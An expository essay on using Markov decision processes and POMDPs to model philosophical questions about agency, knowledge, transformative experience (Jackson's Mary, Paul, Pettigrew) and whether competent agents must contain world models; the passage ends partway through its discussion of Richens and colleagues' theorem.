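# Modelling philosophical questions about agency with Markov decision processes and rational-agent frameworks

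## Markov decision processes and what it takes to model a philosophical question

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The agent then receives a number, called the reward, and the world moves to its next state. Engineers use MDPs to plan maintenance and steer robots. MDPs are also the usual starting point for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

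Because an MDP is such a simple model of something that chooses, philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers have also used it to study agency itself, including what an agent knows, what it wants and whether it can understand itself. The standard model can rarely express these questions, so they add, remove or change a component to make a modified MDP that can.

The Markov decision process comes from a manufacturing problem. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Richard Bellman (1957) considered a machine that makes items one at a time and may at any stage produce a defective item or break down. Its operator has to decide when to inspect it, when to replace a part and when to carry on, and wants the lowest expected cost per item. Bellman described the machine's state by listing, for each possible source of failure, how many items the machine had made since someone last inspected that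 source. A state includes whatever the modeller thinks bears on the decision. If the modeller leaves a source of failure off the list, no inspection policy can respond to it.

### The parts of the model

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought this work from operations research to an AI audience. They write an MDP as four things:

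- S, a finite set of states of the world (the state space);
- A, a finite set of actions;
- T, the transition function, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- R, the reward function, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that T and R depend only on the present state and action, so learning what happened earlier would not change the probability of any next state or reward. Whether this condition holds depends more on how the modeller describes the world than on the world itself. For example, a ball's position alone does not determine where it will be a moment later, but its position and velocity together do, so a modeller who has listed only positions can repair the model by adding velocities to the state. Anything else in the past that still matters can be added in the same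 way, including promises and debts in a model of people.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state (or a probability for each action). To compare policies one needs a measure of long-run success, and the common choice is the expected sum of future rewards with each further step multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. That sum is the value of the policy. The value of starting in state s under policy π obeys a simple recursion:

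V_π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V_π(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of being here is the reward now plus the discounted average value of wherever one lands. The best achievable value obeys the same recursion with a maximum over actions in it, and this is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

A simple example has two states, A and B. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 per step, or move to state B for a reward of 0 on that step. In state B, the agent receives a reward of 2 on every step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying in A forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Being in B is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, but moving there takes one step, so moving is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. The agent should move immediately, because staying one step first would be worth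 only 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. For a general γ, staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) and moving is worth 2γ/(1 − γ), so staying is better whenever γ is below 0.5.

The best action in the two-state world differs between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.4, even though the world itself is the same. The discount factor is therefore part of the agent's goal, along with the rewards, but it is less clear what it represents. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum equals the expected total reward of an agent whose run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. An impatient agent with γ = 0.9 that lives for ever therefore has the same value function and best policy as a patient one with a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step, though most people would say that these are quite different agents.

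By a standard result, an MDP with discounting and no end date always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, not on the time. An ideal agent in an MDP doesn't need memory, because the modeller has already put everything worth remembering into the state.

### When the agent cannot see the state

That agent also has perfect perception, since it observes the true state at every step. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops this assumption. It keeps S, A, T and R and adds a set of possible observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation for a given action and resulting state. Because the agent can no longer be sure which state it is in, it maintains a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the states. After every action and observation, it updates this distribution by Bayes' rule. It first uses T and the old distribution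 to calculate the probability of each possible new state. It then multiplies each result by the probability of the observation given that state and the action, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a tiger behind one of two closed doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the correct side with probability 0.85. Suppose the agent starts at 50–50 and hears the tiger on the left. The weight for "left" is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, and the weight for "right" is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. Dividing each by their sum gives beliefs of 0.85 and 0.15. Opening the right-hand door is still too risky, because its expected reward is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second noise from the left raises the belief in "left" to about 0.97 and the expected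 reward to roughly +6.7.

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so it is useful only for what the agent learns. Such actions don't require a special category in the model. Every action changes the world, informs the agent, or does both, and the value calculation measures both effects in expected reward.

The best long-run policy for the tiger problem is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard twice more on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the required lead rises to five. A device that follows this policy needs only a running count, not probabilities. An agent can therefore behave exactly as the belief state prescribes without containing one, even though the belief state is a natural place to look for what an agent knows. The mathematics leaves open whether such a device believes anything about tigers.

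A POMDP agent does not know which state it is in, but it knows the list of states, the transition probabilities and the reliability of its observations. The method takes as given what Kaelbling and colleagues call "a complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics. This assumption rules out wishful thinking. To solve a POMDP, one turns it into an ordinary MDP whose states are the belief states, and the reward for a belief is the average reward over the states it covers, weighted by their probability. Kaelbling and colleagues raise the worry that this rewards the agent for merely believing that things are going well. They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model, so those beliefs match the true probabilities.

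A more radical step is to do without states of the world. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an environment is a function that takes the whole history so far and the agent's next action, and returns a probability for each next observation. Only the agent has states, which sort histories into finitely many groups that it treats alike. An MDP is then the special case in which these probabilities depend only on the latest observation and the action. The paper takes up the obvious objection that learning needs something to repeat, whereas an agent can never return to an earlier history, as *Position* (2026) stresses. In a history-based model, two situations count as the same only because of how the agent compresses its past. This is attractive to a philosopher because the agent no longer gets its concepts from the designer of its world, though somebody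 still has to choose the possible observations and the groups.

### Where knowledge, goals and the self would have to be

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory in the philosophy of action is, roughly, that something is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. One can try to match these mental states with the parts of an MDP.

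No component of the basic model obviously represents the agent's knowledge. The transition function T and reward function R describe the world, and the person who solves the equations uses them, but the resulting policy only lists an action for each state. A POMDP adds a belief state, which represents only the agent's beliefs about which of the listed states is the actual one. In a history-based model, the candidate for this role is the agent's compressed record of its past.

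Goals have a component from the start, in the reward function and the discount factor. It is a strong assumption that a single number can stand for everything an agent cares about, and the classic defence of it comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s considered a person choosing between lotteries, that is, between outcomes that come with given probabilities. They asked what the person's preferences must be like, and four axioms suffice:

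- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the person prefers the first lottery to the second and the second to the third, they prefer the first to the third.
- **Continuity:** if the person ranks three lotteries best, middle and worst, then some chance mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to them as the middle one.
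- **Independence:** blending the same chance of some third lottery into both options does not change which of the two the person prefers.

Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some numerical utility, and their preferences fix the numbers except for the zero point and unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with preferences and derive the utility, whereas someone building an MDP specifies the rewards and derives the behaviour. Their theorem assigns one utility to a whole outcome, which may be an entire history, and does not show that this utility can be split into rewards collected step by step. The further claim that it always can is called the reward hypothesis.

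An MDP has no component for the self. Every explanation of an MDP uses the word "agent", but nothing in S, A, T or R corresponds to it. The policy comes closest, but it is the solution to the problem, not part of the world the problem describes. Actions change the state, but no action can alter, damage or reveal the policy. A modeller can include the agent's battery, body or failing memory in the state, but these are then part of the agent's environment, just as the weather would be.

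The other way is to add the missing part. In *Qualia Optimization*, the computer scientist Philip Thomas (2025) takes an MDP, makes reward optional and gives the agent its own state, which he calls its memory. The memory includes everything about the agent that can influence what happens later, including the parameters of its policy. At each step, the environment produces a perception, the perception and the old memory determine the new memory (perhaps with some randomness), and the action depends on the new memory.

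A dispute in the philosophy of action has the same structure. David Velleman objected that the standard theory, which explains an action by the mental states that cause it, leaves out the person's participation, because a person can disown any of the desires that move them. He proposed adding a motive that nobody can disown, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that no desire could be the agent, since agents deliberate and decide and desires do not. On his view, the human agent is the human being who acts. Taking Velleman's side would require adding something to the four components of an MDP, while someone who agreed with Mele could leave them unchanged and say that the agent is whatever the modeller is using the model to describe.

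### Explication and three questions to ask of a model

The most useful account of replacing a vague concept with an exact one is still that of Rudolf Carnap, the German-born logical empiricist, who called this explication and described it most fully in 1950. The vague concept is the explicandum and its exact replacement is the explicatum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, he named four criteria for the replacement, each a matter of degree. It should be exact, with a place in a clear formal framework. It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve the same intended uses, though it may differ considerably, as when biologists rightly stopped counting whales as fish. It should be fruitful, meaning that it connects with established theory or allows people to state general laws. Finally, it should be simple, but simplicity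 only decides between candidates that meet the other three criteria equally well.

Carnap's own best example was confirmation. When scientists say that evidence confirms a theory, they can mean that the theory is now probable or that it is now more probable than before. Carnap defined the two concepts separately. In the first, the theory's probability given the evidence exceeds some threshold; in the second, it exceeds the theory's earlier probability. Carl Hempel had shown that a few truisms about confirmation together imply, absurdly, that every statement confirms every other. Separating the two concepts removes the paradox, because some of the truisms hold for one and some for the other.

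Peter Strawson objected that to replace the concept that puzzled us is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Carnap answered that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, so nothing of value is lost when a precise concept replaces the original. He seems to be right about confirmation, where the ambiguity was real and caused the problem. That does not show that every puzzle about knowledge or the self comes from imprecise language, and Strawson's complaint is fair whenever somebody proves a theorem about an exact substitute and presents it as a discovery about the original concept.

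Some researchers still want an explication of agency. Sensorimotor AI's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that David Abel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, opened a talk in March 2026 by claiming that "agency" is now where "computation" was before Alan Turing defined it.

Carnap's tests lead to three practical questions about any modified MDP. The first is what the modeller added, because exactness requires the philosophical notion to have a definite place in the formalism. Simplicity favours the smallest addition that is sufficient. The second is what the model then settles, because a fruitful addition has consequences that nobody could simply read off from it. The third, which guards against Strawson's complaint, is what the modeller stipulated. Whatever a model yields was already implicit in its assumptions, and if the disputed point is itself one of them, the derivation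 has not advanced the dispute at all.

The tiger problem can serve as a trial run for modelling a philosophical question. Kaelbling and colleagues added observations and their probabilities to the Markov decision process. Solving the model shows how much evidence the agent needs before acting: two more observations favouring one location than the other, which most people would not guess. The modellers specified by hand the two possible locations, the payoffs, the 0.85 probability that an observation is correct, and the agent's certainty about all of these. The model can therefore help explain when to stop gathering evidence, but not how anyone comes to know that there are two doors and one tiger.

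### What philosophers are asking of these models now

Thomas and the philosopher Eleonore Neufeld organised the first Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium, an invitational meeting held at the University of Massachusetts Amherst on 1 and 2 May 2026. The programme, *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, lists eight talks on subjects from curiosity to moral responsibility. The organisers wanted the meeting to lead to technical changes in reinforcement learning as well as philosophical commentary on it.

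Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) presented the clearest modified MDP at the meeting. He observed that in a standard MDP, the reward is both the signal the agent learns from and the thing it is trying to get. He separated the two. In his model, a hidden parameter fixes what is of basic value to the agent, and reward signals are only evidence about that parameter, much as the image on the retina is evidence about distance. A rational agent therefore has no reason to stimulate its own reward signal, since that would produce misleading evidence. The model also shows when learning fails. If healthy eating is what has basic value but the signal tracks sugar, the agent never finds this out. De Font-Reaulx built in the assumption that there is a fixed quantity of basic value to estimate.

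Chandra Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* draws a conclusion about responsibility from the standard model without changing it. Sripada argues that an agent with accurate values that makes no mistakes can only choose what its reward function favours. It also can't learn a better reward function, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. If someone has given it a bad one, it is therefore not truly responsible for the bad things it does. Sripada rejects several ways of avoiding this conclusion. Adding randomness makes the agent less predictable but no freer. Adding a higher-order reward function that selects among lower ones leaves the same problem, because the higher-order function is itself fixed. He also rejects the comparison of rewards to a Bayesian's prior beliefs, which enough evidence will correct. He thinks the reward function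 corresponds instead to the measure of accuracy by which the Bayesian's beliefs count as good or bad, which evidence would not lead the Bayesian to revise.

The argument relies on a feature that the formalism has by definition, not on the usual premises about determinism and the distant past. In the formalism, all of an agent's aims trace back to one function set in advance. As Sripada says, whether human beings are built this way is an open empirical question.

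John Martin (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, approached the missing self through memory. He placed simple learning programs in a grid world, with and without a visible path to the goal. Learners that could see an optimal path performed better than learners of the same size that couldn't, and small learners gained the most. The path held some of the information they would otherwise have had to remember, which makes it harder to say where the agent ends.

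Two of the talks were about experience. Thomas asked how one might design learning systems if the quality of their experiences, supposing they had any, mattered as well as their performance. Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, asked which states of a system could be experiences that feel good or bad. Reward is a less obvious candidate than it seems, because in one common form of training the network processes its input before the reward adjusts its connections. The reward therefore can't affect how the network handled that input, so on Butlin's account the network has no good or bad experience of it, whatever the reward's value.

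## Learning what a new kind of experience is like

The agent in the tiger problem knows from the start every observation it could receive, but people often don't. Someone who has been colour-blind since birth and gains normal vision after an operation sees red for the first time, and it is hard to believe that they could have learned what that would be like from any amount of reading. Philosophers have argued for decades about what such a person learns, and in 2024 three psychologists and a philosopher tried to model this learning with a POMDP.

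### Mary and the black-and-white room

The best-known version of the case is in Frank Jackson's *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), which describes a scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact from black-and-white books and television, including everything about how brains respond to colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson's knowledge argument is that she already knew every physical fact, so some facts are not physical, and physicalism (the view that the world is entirely physical) is false.

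Jackson claims only that Mary did not know what seeing red was like, not that she could not have imagined it. He thinks she lacked more than the consequences of what she already knew, since on leaving the room she won't say that she could have worked it all out. He also says that her important discovery is about other people, whose experiences of tomatoes had a feature she had missed. Before her release, there were no facts about her own experiences of red for her to miss. In a survey cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82 per cent of respondents agreed with his starting point, that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red.

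David Lewis accepted that Mary gains something but denied that it is a fact. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. Gaining information means ruling out possibilities, and he thinks tasting Vegemite rules out none. The taster instead gains the ability to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict their own behaviour by imagining it, such as whether they would take a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

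Lewis illustrates this with a machine that has two parts. One stores descriptions and reasons about them. The other makes a template of any pattern it meets and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. We have no reason to expect such a machine to make templates from descriptions alone. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability, not information. Lewis suggests that people might be rather like this machine.

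In reply, Jackson imagines that Mary, just after seeing her first tomato, remembers a lecture on scepticism about other minds. She worries about whether she knows what other people experience or is generalising from a single case. Her abilities stay the same throughout, so her worry must be about whether she has learned a fact, not about her abilities. Jackson admits that this is not a proof, and he later became a physicalist.

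The philosopher Earl Conee raised a different objection to the ability reply, using a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Martha can visualise any shade between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she has seen. She now has the ability to imagine cherry red, but she doesn't know what it looks like until she imagines it.

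Most physicalists have instead held that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Similarly, a man called John who has forgotten his name may know that John is in Amsterdam and still have to find out that he himself is there.

### From Mary to everyday choices

The philosopher L. A. Paul discussed the problem outside the debate about physicalism in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of durian, a fruit that people compare to dead rats and either love or hate. Someone who has never tasted durian can't learn from this description what it tastes like or whether they will love it. Paul's most discussed case is becoming a parent. Such experiences may also change what a person values, which is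 a separate problem.

Not every new experience is of this kind. Somebody who knows the taste of avocados, raspberries and milkshakes can probably guess the taste of an avocado-raspberry milkshake. In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (2024), Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, including Paul, look for a measurable difference between the two cases. They consider an "ordinary Mary", who knows about as much as a scientist does today, rather than Jackson's Mary, who knows every physical fact.

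### A flat world gains a dimension

Their simulation borrows from Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland*, whose characters live in two dimensions and see every object as a line. They can still tell shapes apart by walking round them, because a circle looks equally wide from everywhere and a square does not. The simulated agent has to identify an object in the same way. Its POMDP has these parts:

- **States:** the agent's position on a 10 × 10 grid, the direction it is facing, which of four rectangles is present (2 × 4, 2 × 2, 3 × 2 or 4 × 2) and where that rectangle is. The grid has a second layer above it, which the agent cannot reach at first.
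- **Actions:** moving in one of four directions or jumping, looking in one of four directions or down, and guessing one of the four objects, which ends the run. In the flat world, jumping and looking down do nothing.
- **Observations:** five binary digits, one for each part of the agent's field of view, which show whether the object is in that part.
- **Rewards:** −0.10 for each move or turn, +2,000 for a correct guess and −1,000 for a wrong one.

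The agent knows its own position and direction but starts with no idea which object is present. If it guesses immediately, its expected reward is 0.25 × 2,000 − 0.75 × 1,000 = −250. Another look reduces the reward by only 0.10, while a right guess yields 3,000 more than a wrong one. Ignoring discounting, another look is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct guess by more than one in 30,000, so the agent keeps looking until it is practically certain.

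Ongchoco and colleagues represent a new kind of experience by enlarging the agent's observation space. In one condition, jumping now takes the agent to the upper layer, and looking down from there gives it one of four new observations, which correspond to seeing the object from above. In the comparison condition, the world stays flat but grows to 12 × 12, and the agent's observations work as before.

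In this model, an agent's beliefs are its probability distribution over states, and its knowledge is its policy. Gaining new knowledge therefore means changing policy, and the question is how much the old policy helps the agent find the new one. The time this takes doesn't answer the question on its own, because some worlds are harder than others. Each agent is therefore compared with a scrambled twin, whose starting policy is the same except that the actions are randomly shuffled among the belief states, so the twin has just as much stored material but all of it is useless.

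If the agent with the intact policy takes about as long to learn in the new world as its copy with the scrambled policy, its old knowledge did not help it there. This is the proposed sign of an epistemically transformative experience. If the agent learns much faster than the copy, it could build on what it knew and the experience was not transformative, though the distinction is one of degree.

They measured learning by the computing time of SARSOP, a program that solves POMDPs by improving a policy in rounds until further changes hardly matter. To check this measure, they scrambled parts of a finished policy for the flat world and timed the repair. The less the agent still knew, the longer the repair took. It averaged 18.48 seconds with 75 per cent of the policy intact, 26.60 seconds with half intact and 30.07 seconds with a quarter intact.

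They then ran each condition of the main experiment 1,000 times. In the world with a new dimension, the agent with its old policy took 6.70 seconds on average and the scrambled agent took 6.78. This difference was not statistically significant, and both averages are precise to within about 0.15 seconds, so any real advantage from the old policy must have been tiny. In the larger flat world, the averages were 8.35 and 73.05 seconds, so the old policy made the agent almost nine times as fast.

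### What changed in the policy

Computing time shows that the old policy was useless in the new dimension but not what replaced it. The authors therefore compared the policies directly. They turned each policy into a set of probabilities for the possible actions, with better actions more probable, and measured how far the old and new probabilities differed in each belief state. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

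KL(P, Q) = Σ P(a) · log [ P(a) / Q(a) ]

The sum is over the actions a, and it is zero when P and Q are the same. Changes matter more where the agent spends more time, so each location was weighted by how often the agent visited it in 500 simulated runs from random starting points. The weighted average was 0.024 for the move to three dimensions and 0.004 for the move to the larger flat world. The absolute sizes mean little, because they depend on how strongly the conversion favours the better actions, but the first is six times the second.

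In the larger flat world, the agent mostly changed what it did near the centre of the grid, whereas in the world with a new dimension it changed what it did near the edges. It has the widest view of the object from the edges and had done most of its looking there, so it had given up its main method of identifying objects.

In a final study, 50 people imagined being a circle in Flatland and compared the two new worlds. They judged that the three-dimensional world would be harder to imagine, change their behaviour more and be harder to describe to friends at home. These judgements match the simulation, but only in how they rank two worlds that differ in an obvious way. The result was also weakest for imagination (p = 0.034, against p < 0.001 for the other two questions), the question closest to what philosophers mean by knowing what an experience is like.

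### Does computing time measure knowledge?

A simpler explanation for the main result is that the task is very easy in three dimensions. The agent jumps, looks down and names the object. As Ongchoco and colleagues point out, this is why even the scrambled agent needs less than seven seconds. Old knowledge can save the agent little work when the solution is that short.

Suppose the modellers had put a sign next to the agent's starting point instead of adding a dimension, and the sign used the familiar five digits to show a different code for each object. The agent would only have to turn, read the sign and guess. Its old policy would probably save it no time, so the sign would count as a transformative experience under the proposed test, even though the agent had seen only the usual five digits. Conversely, an agent that gained colour vision in a world where all its old routes still worked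 would adapt quickly, so its new experience would wrongly fail the test.

The paper partly accepts this second point. It says that seeing red would hardly change the policy of an agent that had no use for it, and presents its signature as something that often accompanies transformative learning, not as a definition. It also proposes testing a graded series of worlds. A series that varied the novelty of the observations separately from the difficulty of the task would show which one the signature tracks.

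A deeper difficulty is that SARSOP does not learn from experience. It is a planning program that calculates a policy from a complete description of a world, including what the agent would observe after each action. Given a description of the three-dimensional world, the flat agent could have computed its new policy before leaving home, without ever looking down. Paul's definition requires something that only the experience can teach, even to someone who, like Jackson's Mary, already has the full description. Nothing in the simulation meets that requirement.

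### Does the model take Lewis's side?

The model treats knowledge as policy, which seems to decide the dispute between Jackson and Lewis in advance. Jackson thinks that Mary learns a fact, and an agent in a POMDP most naturally learns facts by ruling out possibilities in its belief state. But the move to three dimensions adds no possibilities to rule out, since the state space stays the same size and in both worlds the agent starts out unsure only about the object. The agent gains only a better way of acting, which looks like Lewis's view.

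It is only half of Lewis's view, however. The abilities he lists are recognising an experience, imagining it and predicting one's own reactions to it. In the simulation, the observation function, which the modellers wrote, does the recognising, and nothing corresponds to imagining. The policy represents an ability Lewis did not list, that of completing a task efficiently. The paper's own example shows how far this is from the abilities he did list: a person who has just gained the ability to see red will change their behaviour at a fruit market but not while reading a black-and-white newspaper. Yet someone who sees a red apple and has no use for the information still finds out what red looks like, whether that means learning a fact or gaining an ability.

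The model therefore doesn't support either side, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. The paper uses "what it's like" to mean only the felt character of an experience, whereas the model makes precise how useful old habits are in a new situation. Strawson's complaint about changing the subject would apply to anyone who cited the timings as evidence about Mary.

### Observations that are not on the agent's list

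The modellers supply the simulation's new observations and specify how probable each one is in every state. A real newcomer to three dimensions would have no such information. Without it, the Bayesian update in a POMDP is undefined. If an observation isn't on the agent's list of possible observations, the agent has no likelihoods to multiply its old probabilities by. If it is on the list but has probability zero in every state, all the products are zero, and rescaling them means dividing zero by zero.

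Adding an entry for "something I have never seen before", with a small probability, would let the flat agent expect surprises and seek them out or avoid them. But the agent would register all surprises as the same event, including the four views from above, so looking down could not help it tell the four objects apart. Someone would still have to divide the entry into four and specify which view goes with which object.

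Ongchoco and colleagues acknowledge that they moved the agent from one world to the other themselves and forced it to relearn. They suggest that modelling a person who prepares for a transformative experience would require an additional "meta-model" that decides when to revise the policy in advance. They also suggest defining what an agent can and cannot imagine in terms of the possible worlds it considers. The 2024 model includes neither addition.

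### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

Paul was mainly concerned with decisions. Suppose someone is thinking about applying to adopt a child. To calculate the expected utility of applying, they need to know how much they would value being a parent, and according to Paul they can't know this until they are one. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) describes this as a hole in our model of the decision, where the value of the experience should go.

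The objection affects people who want to use expected utility to make a choice or to justify one afterwards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach avoids it by deriving utilities from preferences, so a person who already prefers one option has nothing more to find out.

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that decision theory can treat this like any other uncertainty. People who don't know how much they would value parenthood can include each possible value among the states of the world and give it a probability, just as they would if they didn't know whether it will rain. They don't need to know what being a parent is like, because the calculation uses only the numerical values and their probabilities.

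Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, gives an example in which 30 per cent of parents value being a parent at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10. A person who has no other evidence and is sure that the application will succeed can use these percentages as probabilities. The expected utility of applying is then 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. If remaining childless is worth 0, they should not apply, even though 70 per cent of parents are glad to be parents.

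Paul accepts that people can form such probabilities but thinks that a decision based on them is inauthentic. Somebody who chooses this way relies on statistics about others instead of their own point of view, much like a person who follows the moral rules of their society without sharing them. Pettigrew answers that a person who defers to society uses society's values in the calculation, whereas the would-be parent uses the survey to learn about their own values. The would-be parent would stop relying on the survey if they discovered that the parents in it had quite different values from theirs in everything else. This seems a good answer, since people consult others about their own future reactions all the time.

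Pettigrew's calculation weights the value of each outcome by its probability. A later article on the value of risk in transformative experience objects that risk is itself part of the value of some of these experiences, which is a problem for solutions in the style of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

Pettigrew's method also requires the person to know which experience they are uncertain about. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite knows that it exists, can ask people who have tried it, and can assign probabilities to how much they will like it. The agent in the flat world has no entry for seeing an object from above, so it cannot assign probabilities to how much it would like that experience.

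## Whether acting well requires knowing the world

A commuter who catches the 8.14 train every morning may never be late and still have no idea how reliable the other trains are. A good habit can be enough to achieve a single goal. It is less clear whether habits are enough for an agent that achieves many goals, or whether such an agent must have a model of its world, meaning a way to predict the likely results of each action.

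The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can respond directly to what it senses and needs no inner representation. Many learning programs are similarly "model-free" and adjust their policy by trial and error without predicting the next state. Others are "model-based" and plan with explicit predictions.

### The good regulator theorem

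A famous early argument that models are unavoidable came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. In the abstract of *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby claim that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it controls, though the title omits the simplicity condition.

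According to John Wentworth's post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, the mathematician John Baez doubted that Conant and Ashby's paper proves what it sets out to prove. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) say in *General agents contain world models* that the proof shows something much weaker, namely that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby treat this policy as the model because it assigns an action to each state of the system. But the policy could assign the same action to every state, in which case it would represent nothing.

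Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem by changing what counts as a model. An observer first chooses a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of combined states, all of them good, that the pair never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then attribute a belief to each internal state x of the agent:

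ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany x in R. If a thermostat's heater is on in R only when the room is below 23 °C, the observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is below 23 °C whenever the heater is on. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way change consistently. After each action and sensor reading, a person who knew how the environment works could have reached the new belief from the old one, perhaps forgetting some details.

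This theorem applies to every good regulator, even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer attributes to it a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial, and they stress that all such models belong to the observer as much as to the agent. They suggest that a model becomes less trivial as the agent's states become more intertwined with its environment's, but they don't yet have a measure of this.

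### A theorem about agents with many goals

The doorstop has only one goal. Richens and colleagues ask what must be true of an agent that can pursue many goals, and their argument uses three premises.

The first is that the world is a controlled Markov process, which is an MDP without rewards or a discount factor. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always observes the current state.

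The second is about goals. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, and sequences combine with "or". For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to repair a machine through a fixed series of operations, or to find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

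The third premise is that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and one with δ = 1 may fail completely. The agent is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues don't assume anything about how the agent was built or trained, or require its preferences to satisfy axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

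They prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an optimal agent and a true probability of 0.3, the bound on the error is about 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.0065 at depth 10,001, so making the goals a hundred times deeper makes the bound ten times tighter. A less competent agent, with δ = 0.9, has the same bound as an optimal one if it maintains that δ on goals about ten times as deep. When δ is small and the depth n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

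The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times p. An agent can be very good at such goals and still treat some unlikely outcomes as impossible.

### Reading one probability off the agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for finding any one transition probability by giving the agent different goals and observing its first action. Suppose a stiff door opens with probability 0.3 when a robot pushes it. An investigator who doesn't know this number gives the robot a choice between two compound goals. For either goal, the robot must press a button and then push the door ten times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

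The robot has no time limit for returning to the door between pushes, and since every state is reachable, a sensible policy always gets it back there. Its chance of success therefore depends only on k and the probability that the door opens. The robot has to commit to an option with its first action, so the investigator can see which option it considers better without observing any pushes.

| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | An optimal robot presses |
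|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |

The robot switches at k = 3, so the investigator estimates the probability at about 3/10. This estimate is rough, because with ten pushes the robot would also switch at 3 if the true probability were 0.34. With 100 pushes, it would switch at 30 if the probability were 0.3 and at 34 if it were 0.34, so longer goals give a more precise estimate. The estimate also depends on the robot's competence. A robot with δ = 0.4 could switch at k = 2, where the worse option is still more than 60 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

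These goals are rather artificial, since nobody wants a door to open at most three times in ten. The choice amounts to a bet on how often the door will open, so one might object that an agent that is good at such goals is by definition good at estimating probabilities, and that the theorem assumes most of what it proves.

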